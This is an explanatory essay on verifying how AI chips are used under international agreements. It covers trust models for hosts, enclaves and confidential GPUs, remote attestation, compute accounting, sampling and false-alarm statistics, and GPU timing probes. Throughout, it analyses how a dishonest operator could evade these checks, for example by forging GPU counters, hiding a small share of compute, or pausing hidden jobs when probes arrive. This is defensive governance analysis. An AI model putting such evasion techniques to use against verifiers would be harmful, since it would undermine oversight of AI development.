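# Trust models for verifying AI compute use: what can be learned with untrusted hosts, host enclaves, trusted hosts and confidential GPUs

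## Which parts of the machine can be trusted, and by whom?

Verifying AI compute use means checking from outside what a set of AI chips has been doing. For example, a verifier might check whether a data centre that declares only ordinary use of existing models is secretly training a new one. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform the same few operations on many numbers at once, and the largest AI projects run thousands of them for months. Much of the interest in verification comes from people who think about international agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state will hesitate to restrain its own AI projects if it cannot confirm that its rivals show the same restraint. They also want verification to keep models, data and code confidential, so inspectors cannot simply be allowed to read everything.

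The *prover* owns or operates the hardware and makes claims about its use. The *verifier* checks those claims remotely, and an *enforcer*, which may be the same body, acts on the findings. Nearly all of the verifier's evidence comes from the prover's own machines, so what it can learn from a usage log or a chip's activity counter depends on whether it has reason to trust the parts that produced the data and passed it on. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU has no sealed log of its own activity.

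### The path of a single job

A GPU sits inside an ordinary server, and the rest of that server is the *host*. The host consists of the CPU (the general-purpose processor), main memory, the operating system, the driver that operates the GPU, and usually a hypervisor, which is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. When a user's question reaches a chatbot company's server, a program on the CPU starts the job and hands the heavy arithmetic to the GPU driver. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), the driver allocates the GPU's memory and processing units, schedules tasks across the cores, and adjusts settings such as voltage to suit the load. Commands and data then leave the host over PCIe, the bus between the CPU and the GPU.

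*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes the rest of the route on NVIDIA hardware. Commands arrive in queues, and a command processor on the GPU forwards each one to the right engine. A copy engine moves data between the host's memory and the GPU's. The compute engine distributes the program, in groups of 32 parallel threads, over many streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of cores that do the arithmetic. The cores read data from the GPU's own memory, which on the H100 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor. They can read HBM much faster than they can fetch the same data across PCIe, and some of the timing tests for hostile machines depend on that difference in speed. The result goes back over PCIe and out through the host's network card, so a remote verifier can communicate with the GPU only through the host.

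Several parties control parts of the machine. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the owner of the data, the owner of the model or program, and the owner of the computing platform, who has full control over the device. In a cloud, the platform owner is the *operator*. It runs the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, and it has physical access to the machine, so it can also tap the PCIe bus. The *tenant*, who rents the machine, controls what runs inside its own virtual machine. The chip vendor writes the firmware that runs on the GPU.

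NVIDIA writes the driver, but it runs on the CPU, where whoever administers the operating system can change it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) added tracing code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver and loaded modified libraries to study NVIDIA's closed-source components. A prover could make similar changes for other purposes. Replacing the GPU's firmware is harder, because a security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware images, which the driver delivers, before starting them. This check keeps out the operator's code, but it doesn't help a verifier find out what NVIDIA's own code does, and most of that code is closed-source.

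When an AI company runs its own data centre, it is both operator and tenant, so as the prover it controls everything except what the vendors contribute.

### Enclaves and attestation

A system's *trusted computing base* is every component that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, the base on an ordinary cloud server includes the hardware, the host operating system, the hypervisor, the guest operating system and the application's own software. A bug in any of the privileged layers affects the security of the whole system.

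A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or *enclave*, is meant to reduce the number of parts that must be trusted. The processor isolates an area for running code that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, provided the hardware works as designed. It decrypts data arriving from main memory, works on it inside the isolated area, and encrypts it again on the way out, using keys that no software on the machine can access. The operating system and hypervisor still run the machine, but they can access the enclave's data only as ciphertext. They can still switch the enclave off, because these designs protect secrecy and integrity but do not guarantee that the code will keep running.

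Two kinds of trusted execution environment are in use. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, which leaves little code to review but requires developers to split their software into protected and unprotected parts. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, called a *confidential virtual machine* (CVM). A CVM can run unmodified software, but its trusted computing base is much larger. Wang and Oswald consider a smaller base generally better but warn against ranking two designs by size alone.

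An enclave is useful to a distant party only if that party can check that it exists and what it contains. The usual way to check starts when the machine powers on. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists the boot order: code in read-only memory on the CPU, firmware that prepares memory and devices, a bootloader, the operating system's kernel, a hypervisor if there is one, and finally applications. In a *measured boot*, the machine records a hash of each stage as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an internet standards body's reference text on the subject, describes how read-only code measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. Each measurement depends on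 the component that made it. Nothing measures the first component, so the verifier relies on the manufacturer's endorsement of it.

For an enclave, the chain can start later. The untrusted host copies the program into memory and hands it to the processor, which hashes the contents before the program runs.

*Remote attestation* sends the fingerprint to the verifier. The verifier first sends a fresh random number, so that the prover cannot replay an old report. The processor produces a report containing that number, the fingerprint of the loaded code, the processor model and the firmware version, and signs it with a hardware-protected key. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from that key up to the vendor's public root certificate, and compares the reported fingerprint with that of the code it expected.

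If everything matches, the verifier has learned that a genuine chip of a known type, with known firmware, loaded this exact code at launch. People routinely read more into it than that. Some of the gaps:

- A verifier who checks the signature but not the hash knows only that a genuine enclave exists somewhere. ANSSI points out that a prover could capture the report in a real enclave and replay it elsewhere, or send it from altered code inside the right enclave.
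- The hash identifies the code without showing that the code does what the prover promised. Someone has to read the source, and then confirm that the source really compiles to the program with that hash.
- Settings can change a program's behaviour without changing its fingerprint. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits, which put heavy emphasis on feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments that a measurement may miss.
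- A launch measurement is a record of one moment. The host can add memory pages to a running enclave, and the attestation report does not reflect them. An attacker who later takes over the kernel could swap libraries or edit configuration files.

Careful design closes some of these gaps. The first memory pages loaded can contain code that starts only software with an approved signature, and each later stage can check the next in the same way. In October 2025, ANSSI judged that customers could build such a chain on their own hardware but not on the CVMs that cloud companies rent out, partly because the cloud company supplies the firmware that boots the virtual machine and often does not release it for review.

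### Four settings

Monfared and colleagues distinguish four situations, according to whether a verifier can trust the host, the GPU, some protected part of the machine, or nothing.

In the **nothing-trusted setting**, the prover may have modified or virtualised both the host and the GPU's firmware, and may use them together to deceive the verifier. Ordinary attestation fails here, so the verifier has to rely on physical behaviour, such as how long the machine takes to answer a puzzle. Monfared and colleagues focus on this setting because it is the most adversarial, though they took their measurements on ordinary NVIDIA T4 and H100 GPUs, not on a machine rigged to deceive.

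In the **host-enclave setting**, the verifier trusts only an enclave on the host and cannot see inside the GPU. Monfared and colleagues write that the host "runs within" a TEE, but they use the enclave only to generate unpredictable challenges and log the responses.

In the **trusted-host setting**, the verifier trusts the whole host, perhaps because it is tamper-resistant or boots only approved software, but does not trust the attached GPU. The host can test the GPU and check whether it responds with the expected timing.

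In the **confidential-GPU setting**, the verifier trusts a CVM and a GPU in its vendor's confidential mode, which authenticate each other and communicate over an encrypted channel. Monfared and colleagues define this setting as involving "both host and GPU", but the host outside the CVM is an adversary here. In NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may control the boot firmware, host operating system and hypervisor, and may read or tamper with bus traffic.

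Monfared and colleagues define each setting in a few sentences, so the component-by-component table below adds some detail. Its last column is based on Gu and colleagues' threat model and on Wang and Oswald's finding that the H100's driver is inside the CVM.

| Component | Who normally controls it | Nothing-trusted | Host-enclave | Trusted-host | Confidential-GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU hardware | CPU vendor | no | yes | yes | yes |
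| Attested code in an enclave or CVM | its developer | no | yes | not needed | yes |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | operator | no | no | yes | no |
| GPU driver | administrator of the system it runs in | no | no | yes | yes, inside the CVM |
| PCIe bus | operator | no | no | unspecified | no, hence the encryption |
| GPU firmware | GPU vendor | no | no | no | yes |
| GPU cores and memory | GPU vendor by design, operator by possession | no | no | no | yes |

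The host-enclave column is an idealisation. SAGE, built by Ivanov and colleagues, is probably the closest thing to a working example. It uses an SGX enclave on the host to check code on an NVIDIA A100 that has no confidential mode. But its trusted computing base also includes the GPU driver, the software library that programs use to reach the GPU, and the basic hardware functions of both chips. Trusting the driver is hard to reconcile with the rest of the threat model, because the driver runs in the operating system that the adversary is assumed to control. Ivanov and colleagues leave moving a driver into the enclave to future work. An earlier research design, HIX, did put the main GPU-control functions inside an enclave, but according to Wang and Oswald it needed changes to the hardware.

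The first three columns, from left to right, are in order of increasing trust. Whatever a verifier can do with nothing trusted it can also do with an enclave, and whatever it can do with an enclave it can also do with a fully trusted host. Compared with the trusted-host setting, the confidential-GPU setting adds trust in the GPU but removes trust in the host operating system and hypervisor, so neither setting contains the other. Both extend the host-enclave setting, if a CVM counts as a large enclave.

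A verification method designed for a trusted host may be useless with a confidential GPU, and vice versa, even though both look like "more trust" than an enclave alone. Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a server runs anything besides its declared work. With a trusted host, the verifier can check the hypervisor's list of virtual machines and inspect every command the driver sends to the GPU, but cannot be sure what the GPU does with those commands. With a confidential GPU, the verifier gets a signed account of the GPU's firmware and mode, but the adversary controls the hypervisor. Gloria Z observes that this hypervisor could start a second CVM with a different model and no monitoring, and the first CVM could not see it. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the adversary can also reassign GPUs from one CVM to another.

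### Trusted by whom

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system that may inform that choice. For example, a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but refuse to trust the same device in someone else's hands, because physical possession makes many attacks possible.

Monfared and colleagues mention "sovereign-control deployments" as a place where the trusted-host setting applies, but the setting depends on who needs to trust the machine. If a government runs a data centre on its own soil with imported GPUs, the ministry that bought the servers, locked the boot process and posted the guards is in a trusted-host setting, with the foreign GPUs as the suspect part. A hospital that rents time in the same building may worry about the ministry's administrators but accept the chip vendors'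 signatures, which puts it in the confidential-GPU setting. A foreign inspector checking compliance with a treaty cannot rely on the boot lock, because the party under inspection holds its keys and could approve any software, including software that writes false logs. Unless the inspector is willing to rely on the chip vendors, the same rack is in the nothing-trusted setting.

That last choice may depend on where the vendors are. An inspector from the vendor's home country might accept its signatures, while the ministry might suspect that the vendor would sign whatever its government asked. An agreement between rivals needs evidence that both sides accept, and each side is likely to be most suspicious of the component the other prefers. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors headquartered in one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty. In their overview of verification methods,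 Baker and colleagues also mark components by whether the verifier trusts them. They list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for security features built into AI chips, and they propose separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted.

One proposal is to re-run samples of a prover's work in a purpose-built, neutral data centre that all parties trust. This would require trusting both the host and the GPU, a combination that none of the four settings includes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that much of the data centre's hardware would be untrusted at first, because the parties would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability.

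### Good faith and resistance to attack

A "yes" in the table also assumes both that the people who designed, built and supplied a component acted in good faith and that the component withstands attack by whoever has access to it. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true.

The familiar case is a vendor that acts in good faith but makes chips that are vulnerable to attack. Plundervolt, for example, used the voltage controls of Intel processors to cause calculation errors and leak secret keys from SGX enclaves. Firmware updates can deal with many flaws of this sort, and a verifier can protect itself by rejecting reports from chips with outdated firmware. Updates don't help in the opposite case, where the chip resists attack but the people who control its keys can't be trusted. Anyone who holds a vendor's certification keys, or can create chip keys that the vendor's root will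 certify, could in principle issue valid reports for any code without possessing a chip, so the chip's physical resistance to tampering is irrelevant. For this threat, Gloria Z considers remedies such as open chip designs and dividing trust among several parties' keys.

With confidential GPUs, a verifier has to trust the keys and engineering of more than one company. NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine (CVM), and Gu and colleagues' test machine paired AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs, so its verifier would be relying on both vendors. The CVM has full privileges to configure the GPU, and Gu and colleagues conclude that a compromise of the CVM effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

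ANSSI lists four possible attackers on an enclave: another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or a party in its supply chain, including anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier. Hardware vendors explicitly exclude the last two from their security promises. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer worried about a careless or nosy provider. In compute verification, however, the prover is often both the administrator and the physical owner, with months to work undisturbed, and a state may also have influence over a manufacturer.

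ANSSI does not consider confidential computing secure enough even against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises users worried about such attacks to move to a provider they trust or to hardware they physically control. Cloud customers can follow this advice, but a verifier cannot because it has to check the machines of the operator it distrusts.

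## What must a verifier show about how compute was used?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that depends on "chip-use verification". The paper defines this as any method that gives insight into what particular chips are running, so that inspectors can tell acceptable activities from prohibited ones. That definition covers several quite different claims about how compute was used.

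Suppose a company declares that the 10,000 GPUs in its data centre spent last month on *inference* (running a finished model to answer users' questions) and ran only one approved model. Checking this declaration involves at least six claims. Gloria Z uses a coarser division, in which declarations must be accurate, adhere to policy, and be complete.

| Claim | In the example | Gloria Z's category |
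|---|---|---|
| Identity | This reply came from GPU 4,127 on the register | needed for all three |
| Occurrence | GPU 4,127 really ran the job in the log | accuracy |
| Quantity | The job took about as many operations as the log states | accuracy |
| Kind | The job was inference, on the approved model | accuracy, then policy-adherence |
| Exclusivity | GPU 4,127 did nothing besides its declared work | completeness |
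| Completeness | The company has declared all relevant chips and all their work, up to a stated bound | completeness |

Evidence for one claim about how compute was used does not always support another. A signature made with a chip's own key shows which chip signed the message, but not whether the chip did any other work. The correct answer to a long calculation shows that some machine did the calculation, but not which machine or what else it was doing at the time.

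How much compute was used and what kind of work it did are also separate questions. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think that cloud companies could probably estimate both from billing records and basic technical data about their hardware. Learning finer details, such as which data a customer trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) likewise list classifying workloads, verifying workloads and verifying chip location as separate research problems.

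There is fairly good evidence that a verifier can identify the kind of work a single chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. But Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they have in mind, partly because developers increasingly use inference to generate training data. A verifier also can't tell which model a chip ran just from knowing that it ran inference.

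To check policy-adherence, the verifier judges whether a job is allowed, having already accepted the description of it. A company could honestly declare a forbidden training run and hope that nobody notices.

Gloria Z uses "completeness" to cover both chips missing from the register and hidden work on known chips. It helps to separate *exclusivity*, the claim about a given chip, from *completeness*, the claim about everything, because they need different evidence. Tests on a machine may show that it had no spare capacity, but a verifier needs sales records, inspections, intelligence or whistleblowers to rule out another machine in a different building. Completeness holds if every registered chip passes on exclusivity and the register has no gaps.

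### Why negative claims are harder

Identity, occurrence, quantity and kind are positive claims, about something that happened. Exclusivity and completeness are negative claims: nothing else happened.

A prover that wants the verifier to accept a positive claim will help to prove it. One good piece of evidence may be enough, and if the evidence is poor, the verifier doesn't accept the claim. For a negative claim, the prover may have strong reasons not to help. It can leave a job out of its log, and the log then looks the same as if the job had never run.

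To confirm the positive claim that a declared job took place, Baker and colleagues would have the verifier check the job's record for faithfulness and uniqueness. The record is faithful if running the declared job again gives the declared result, and unique if nobody could feasibly have produced it without running the job. The verifier can test faithfulness by re-running random parts of the job. Uniqueness needs further constraints, and it is still unclear which ones would rule out every forgery.

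A few rules need only part of the list. Baker and colleagues say that checking the accuracy of a company's declarations is enough for a rule that requires it to run the model it claims to run, and not a cheaper one. A cap on how many chips a country may own requires a complete register of chips but no knowledge of how they are used.

Most of the rules people propose are more demanding. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, so a single hidden run can violate it. Even rules that require a developer to do something often contain a negative claim, such as that the developer has no hidden models. "Test every frontier model before release" and "disclose all frontier models" both fail if the developer has a hidden frontier model, and "share your best model" fails if the hidden model is better than the one shared.

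*Compute accounting* is one way to prove a negative claim, such as that a data centre ran no undeclared jobs, by accounting for all of its capacity. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to issue receipts for the chip's work. If the receipts, including those for idle time, add up to the data centre's total capacity, there was no capacity left for an undeclared job.

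A verifier could also show that the chips could not have done the forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips. The bandwidth between pods would be enough to serve text but too low for the pods to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the networking equipment without seeing any code. But better methods for training across slow connections would weaken the argument.

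Compute accounting without trusted receipts has large error bars. The verifier knows how many hours the chips were on and how many operations the declared jobs needed. To compare the two, it has to convert operations into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. If the verifier assumes 40% and the prover secretly manages 50%, the prover can finish its declared work in four fifths of the time and use the rest for undeclared work. If the verifier assumes 50% to be safe, an honest prover that manages only 40% cannot explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest provers reach the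 assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since greater efficiency would save them money.

A prover can also make room for undeclared work by overstating how much computation its declared jobs needed. A verifier that accepts the inflated figure could then wrongly conclude that the hardware ran only those jobs.

### How much can one per cent hide?

A fifth is far too much. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the peak speed of an H100 in the draft treaty's figures. If the operator accounts for 99% of the work and hides the rest, the hidden 1% is equivalent to 100 GPUs, or 10¹⁷ operations a second. That would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days (Gloria Z rounds this to "about 100 days").

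The calculation assumes the hidden GPUs run at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 290 days, which is still practical for a determined state. They would pass the lower threshold of 10²², where monitoring begins, in 28 hours at peak speed or just under three days at 40%.

In a year, this data centre can perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the limit of 10²⁴ is 0.3% of that. To rule out a forbidden run lasting a year, a verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of the data centre's capacity. In a data centre ten times the size, the figure would be about 99.97%, because the limit stays the same.

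The treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters is similarly tight, at 16 H100-equivalents, and the 100 hidden GPUs are about six times that. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for a much larger target of thousands of chips running for several months. Even a thousand GPUs at the speed in the example would pass 10²⁴ in 12 days. Baker and colleagues also warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise.

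A prover could also split undeclared work between known and unknown chips, keeping each amount within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each at half the overall limit. This keeps the combined undetected work within that limit, but doubles the precision the verifier needs.

### Sampling

Random checks can find a small violation without examining everything. Let *f* be the fraction of work that is illicit. A single random check misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one illicit job is therefore

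1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 95%. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so 300 checks work as well for a million GPUs as for 10,000 if the illicit fraction is the same. The verifier needs roughly 3/*f* checks for a 95% chance of detection. Finding the 0.3% violation from the year-long example would take about 940. Much lower odds of detection may deter a prover that must stay undetected.

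The formula assumes that every check that lands on illicit work detects it. If only half of those checks do, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection, and the verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95%.

The verifier must also sample from all the work the chips did. If it samples only from the prover's log, it can test the log's accuracy but will never find a job the prover left out. To test exclusivity, the verifier must choose which chips to check and when, without giving the prover time to prepare. Neither kind of sampling covers chips that are missing from the register.

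Some violations also leave very few traces to sample. A prover could join the records of several training runs and present them as one, and the only inconsistencies would be at the joins. If one segment in 10,000 contains a join, checking 300 segments at random has only a 3% chance of finding one. For this case, Baker and colleagues recommend running a low-compute test on every segment instead of a compute-heavy test on a few.

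### False alarms

Testing everything can instead produce too many false alarms. A verifier that tests each of 10,000 GPUs once an hour runs 240,000 tests a day. If the test wrongly flags legitimate work 0.1% of the time, an entirely honest data centre will produce about 240 false alarms a day.

Current classifiers make more mistakes than that. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier trained on nine of the GPU's built-in readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, which would mean about 7,300 false alarms a day in the example. These figures assume that the operator cannot tamper with the readings, and detection was weaker for some kinds of disguised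 training.

If 100 of the 10,000 GPUs were training in secret, the verifier would get about 2,400 true alarms and 7,300 false ones a day at Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, so about three in four alarms would be false. With a higher alarm threshold, the verifier would get fewer false alarms but miss more training.

The verifier could look at the total number of alarms instead of investigating each one. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%, the daily count in an honest data centre will usually stay within about 30 of the expected 240. Five GPUs training around the clock would add nearly 120 alarms, which would stand out. But the verifier has to know the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate might be 0.2%, an honest data centre could produce 480 alarms a day, about as many as a data centre with a 0.1% rate where ten GPUs are training in secret.

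That sort of uncertainty is likely. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on one type of data-centre GPU and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%, but that still allows several times as many errors as before. Errors are also probably correlated. A legitimate program that resembles training may set off the same alarm every hour for weeks, so repeated alarms from one GPU are weaker evidence than independent alarms would be.

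Whole-site measurements avoid thousands of separate tests, but they may be too coarse to reveal a small hidden workload. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for detecting AI training from a data centre's total power draw, using synthetic data because real measurements were not available. It models the total as one dominant workload, either training or inference, plus a background of smaller training jobs. A hidden workload using 1% of the compute would be part of that background.

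False alarms affect sampling too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 300 checks of an honest data centre have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. At 3.06%, the verifier should expect about nine. If the verifier treated every alarm as a violation, it would regularly punish honest provers. Baker and colleagues would start with a request for clarification, then move to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown. At 240 alarms a day, even the requests for clarification would have to be largely automatic.

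## What do timing tests reveal when neither host nor GPU is trusted?

A verifier that trusts neither the host nor the GPU can still send the GPU a puzzle that takes a known amount of work and time the answer with its own clock. If the answer comes late, the GPU may have been busy with something else. Monfared and colleagues built four tests on this idea and ran them alongside ordinary language models, which slowed the answers, often by a lot. It is much harder to infer hidden work from a slow answer, and they offer their tests only as "heuristic indicators of usage", not as proofs.

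### One round, step by step

A round of the basic scheme goes like this:

1. The verifier draws fresh random numbers, called *salts*, and builds one or more puzzles from them. The prover doesn't know the salts beforehand, so it can't prepare the answers.
2. The verifier starts its timer and sends the puzzles in one batch.
3. The GPU solves them in parallel and hashes all the solutions into a single short digest.
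4. The host sends the digest back. The verifier stops its timer, checks the digest, and subtracts a fixed allowance, *t*₀, for network delay.
5. After a set interval, the next round begins.

If the prover returns only a digest, the verifier needs the correct solutions to check it, which could mean repeating all the work. In the fuller descriptions of some puzzles, the prover therefore also returns its outputs, with a short proof where one exists.

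After a number of rounds, the verifier applies a simple rule:

accept if mean round time ≤ 1/λₘᵢₙ

Here λₘᵢₙ is the lowest solving rate the verifier will accept. If the verifier expects at least one solution every two seconds, λₘᵢₙ is 0.5 per second and the limit is two seconds.

The published algorithm counts a round toward the average only if the answer is valid, so a prover that was going to be late could send nonsense to keep that round out of the average. A real verifier would have to count wrong and missing answers as failures.

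The rule is also an indirect way to look for hidden work. It tests whether the prover gave the puzzles at least a certain amount of computing power, so a prover whose chips are faster than the verifier believes can meet that minimum and still have capacity left for hidden work.

Chance also affects the results. Two of the four puzzles are random searches whose solving times follow an exponential distribution, so the standard deviation is as large as the mean. An honest GPU working at exactly the minimum rate has an expected solving time of 1/λₘᵢₙ, so it fails the simple rule nearly half the time (47% with 20 rounds).

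In an appendix, Monfared and colleagues give a better rule. If *S* is the total time for *n* solutions, the verifier accepts when

*S* ≤ χ²(2*n*, 1 − α) / (2λₘᵢₙ) + *nt*₀

where χ²(2*n*, 1 − α) is the value that a chi-square variable with 2*n* degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. The verifier chooses α, which is the chance of wrongly rejecting a GPU that works at exactly the minimum rate. With 20 solutions and α = 5%, the limit on the mean time rises to about 1.39/λₘᵢₙ, before the network allowance. If that GPU's solving times then double, the test catches it 93% of the time. If they rise by a quarter, it catches it only 28% of the time. Catching a 10% slowdown with 95% reliability would take roughly 1,200 solutions.

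Monfared and colleagues suggest an α between 1% and 10%, which is very high for a large data centre. If 10,000 GPUs are tested hourly and all run at the minimum rate, even an α of 1% means 2,400 wrongful rejections a day.

### The four probes

Each puzzle, or *probe*, competes with other work for a different part of the GPU.

| Probe | What the GPU does | Main resource it loads | Honest solving times |
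|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Searches for an input whose hash falls below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | Exponential, widely spread |
| Verifiable delay function | Squares large numbers again and again | General-purpose cores | Almost constant |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiplies large matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target | Tensor cores | Exponential, widely spread |
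| Residency test | Hashes randomly chosen parts of a large stored block | Memory capacity and bandwidth | Short if the block is in the GPU's own memory |

In the *proof-of-work* probe, each attempt succeeds with a small probability *p*, so the GPU needs 1/*p* attempts on average, while the verifier can check a solution with one hash. A GPU that has searched for a minute is no closer to a solution than one that has just started. The hash function, Argon2, needs a lot of memory for each attempt (1 MB in these experiments), which makes the search harder to offload to CPUs or specialised hashing chips.

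A *verifiable delay function* takes a known number of steps that the prover can't do in parallel. The GPU starts with a number *g* and squares it *T* times modulo a large number *N*, which gives

*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

Each squaring needs the result of the one before it. The prover must not know the prime factors of *N*, because they would allow a shortcut. To avoid repeating all *T* squarings, the verifier can use Benjamin Wesolowski's proof. A hash of the inputs determines a prime *q*, and the prover returns π = *g*^⌊2^*T*/*q*⌋ mod *N*. The verifier checks that π^*q* · *g*^*r* equals *y* modulo *N*, where *r* is the remainder of 2^*T* divided by *q*. One chain of squarings would occupy only a small fraction of a GPU, so Monfared and colleagues ran 128 or 256 chains in parallel.

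The *matrix-multiplication* probe most closely resembles AI work. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of a language model's arithmetic. The GPU's tensor cores are circuits that only multiply and add small blocks of matrices. The verifier can check a product with far less computation than the GPU needs to produce it.

In the *residency test*, the verifier has the prover fill a large part of the GPU's HBM with random data. Later, at an unpredictable moment, it sends fresh random numbers and asks for a hash that depends on the numbers and the stored data. The GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still in its memory. If the prover has moved the data to the host to make room for something else, it has to come back across the slower PCIe bus.

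### What other work does to the answers

Monfared and colleagues ran the probes on a T4, a small inference card, and on an H100. On the T4, 1,000 proof-of-work solutions followed the expected exponential curve. They then ran a language model on the T4 while it solved the puzzles. TinyLlama, which took about 2 GB of memory, caused a moderate delay, and Qwen2.5-7B, which took about 9 GB, caused a longer one.

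For the delay function and the matrix probe, the mean times were:

| Model sharing the GPU | Delay function, T4 | Matrix multiplication, H100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.13 s | 2.26 s |
| TinyLlama (2 GB) | 6.87 s (+34%) | 3.00 s (+33%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | 9.25 s (+80%) | 3.80 s (+68%) |
| Llama-2, 16-bit (12 GB) | 6.04 s (+18%) | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 4-bit (48 GB) | not tested | 4.69 s (+107%) |

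The delay function is precise enough to reveal much smaller effects than these. Over 100 runs without a competing model, it averaged 5.216 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds, or about 0.3%. A single batch could show a slowdown of 1% or 2%, whereas a proof-of-work probe would need around 100,000 solutions to show a 1% slowdown reliably.

But the size of the delay does not reliably indicate the size of the hidden job. Llama-2 used the most memory of the three models on the T4 but slowed the delay function the least. Monfared and colleagues attribute this to software, with some models running mostly on tensor cores and others on the general-purpose cores that the delay function needs. On the H100, delays did grow with model size, but Qwen2.5-72B, which has about ten times the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B, added a delay only about 57% longer.

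The matrix test's baseline also varied between experiments. An H100 with no other work averaged 1.32 seconds in one and 2.26 seconds in another, at the same stated difficulty and matrix size. Monfared and colleagues don't explain this 71% difference, which is about as large as the 68% slowdown they attribute to Qwen2.5-7B. Without an explanation, a verifier could not attribute a 68% delay to hidden work. The difficulty setting is also unclear. By the appendix's definition, a difficulty of 10 means 1,024 matrix products on average, which at this size would take an H100 more than a minute at peak speed, far longer than either measured average.

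Many of the published times are also *kernel times*, which software on the tested machine recorded around the GPU's work. This is a sensible way to study contention in a laboratory, but when neither the host nor the GPU is trusted, the prover could forge these times. The verifier can then rely only on the total time it measures with its own clock, which includes delays from the network and the host.

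Every competing job in these experiments was language-model inference. Monfared and colleagues did not compare declared inference alone with declared inference plus a hidden training run, which would be the most useful experiment for detecting secret training in a data centre that declares inference.

### Pausing the hidden work

In all of these experiments, the language model kept running while the GPU solved the puzzle. A dishonest prover controls the driver, so it can instead pause the hidden job when a puzzle arrives, solve the puzzle at full speed, and then resume the job. If the verifier sent one 2.3-second matrix puzzle a minute, this would take up less than 4% of the prover's GPU time. Sending the puzzles at random moments would not prevent this, because the prover only needs to react once a puzzle has arrived.

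All three compute probes are limited because a GPU can switch from one calculation to another almost at once. The verifier learns about the seconds the GPU spends solving a puzzle and very little about the time between puzzles. Back-to-back puzzles would leave no gap to exploit, but they would also leave very little of the GPU for honest work.

Memory takes longer to rearrange, because a PCIe 5.0 connection moves at most about 64 GB a second in each direction. A prover that has moved 60 GB of challenge data to the host needs about a second to bring it back, which makes its answer late. The residency test can therefore reveal something about the period before the challenge, so it is the most promising of the four tests for use on a hostile machine.

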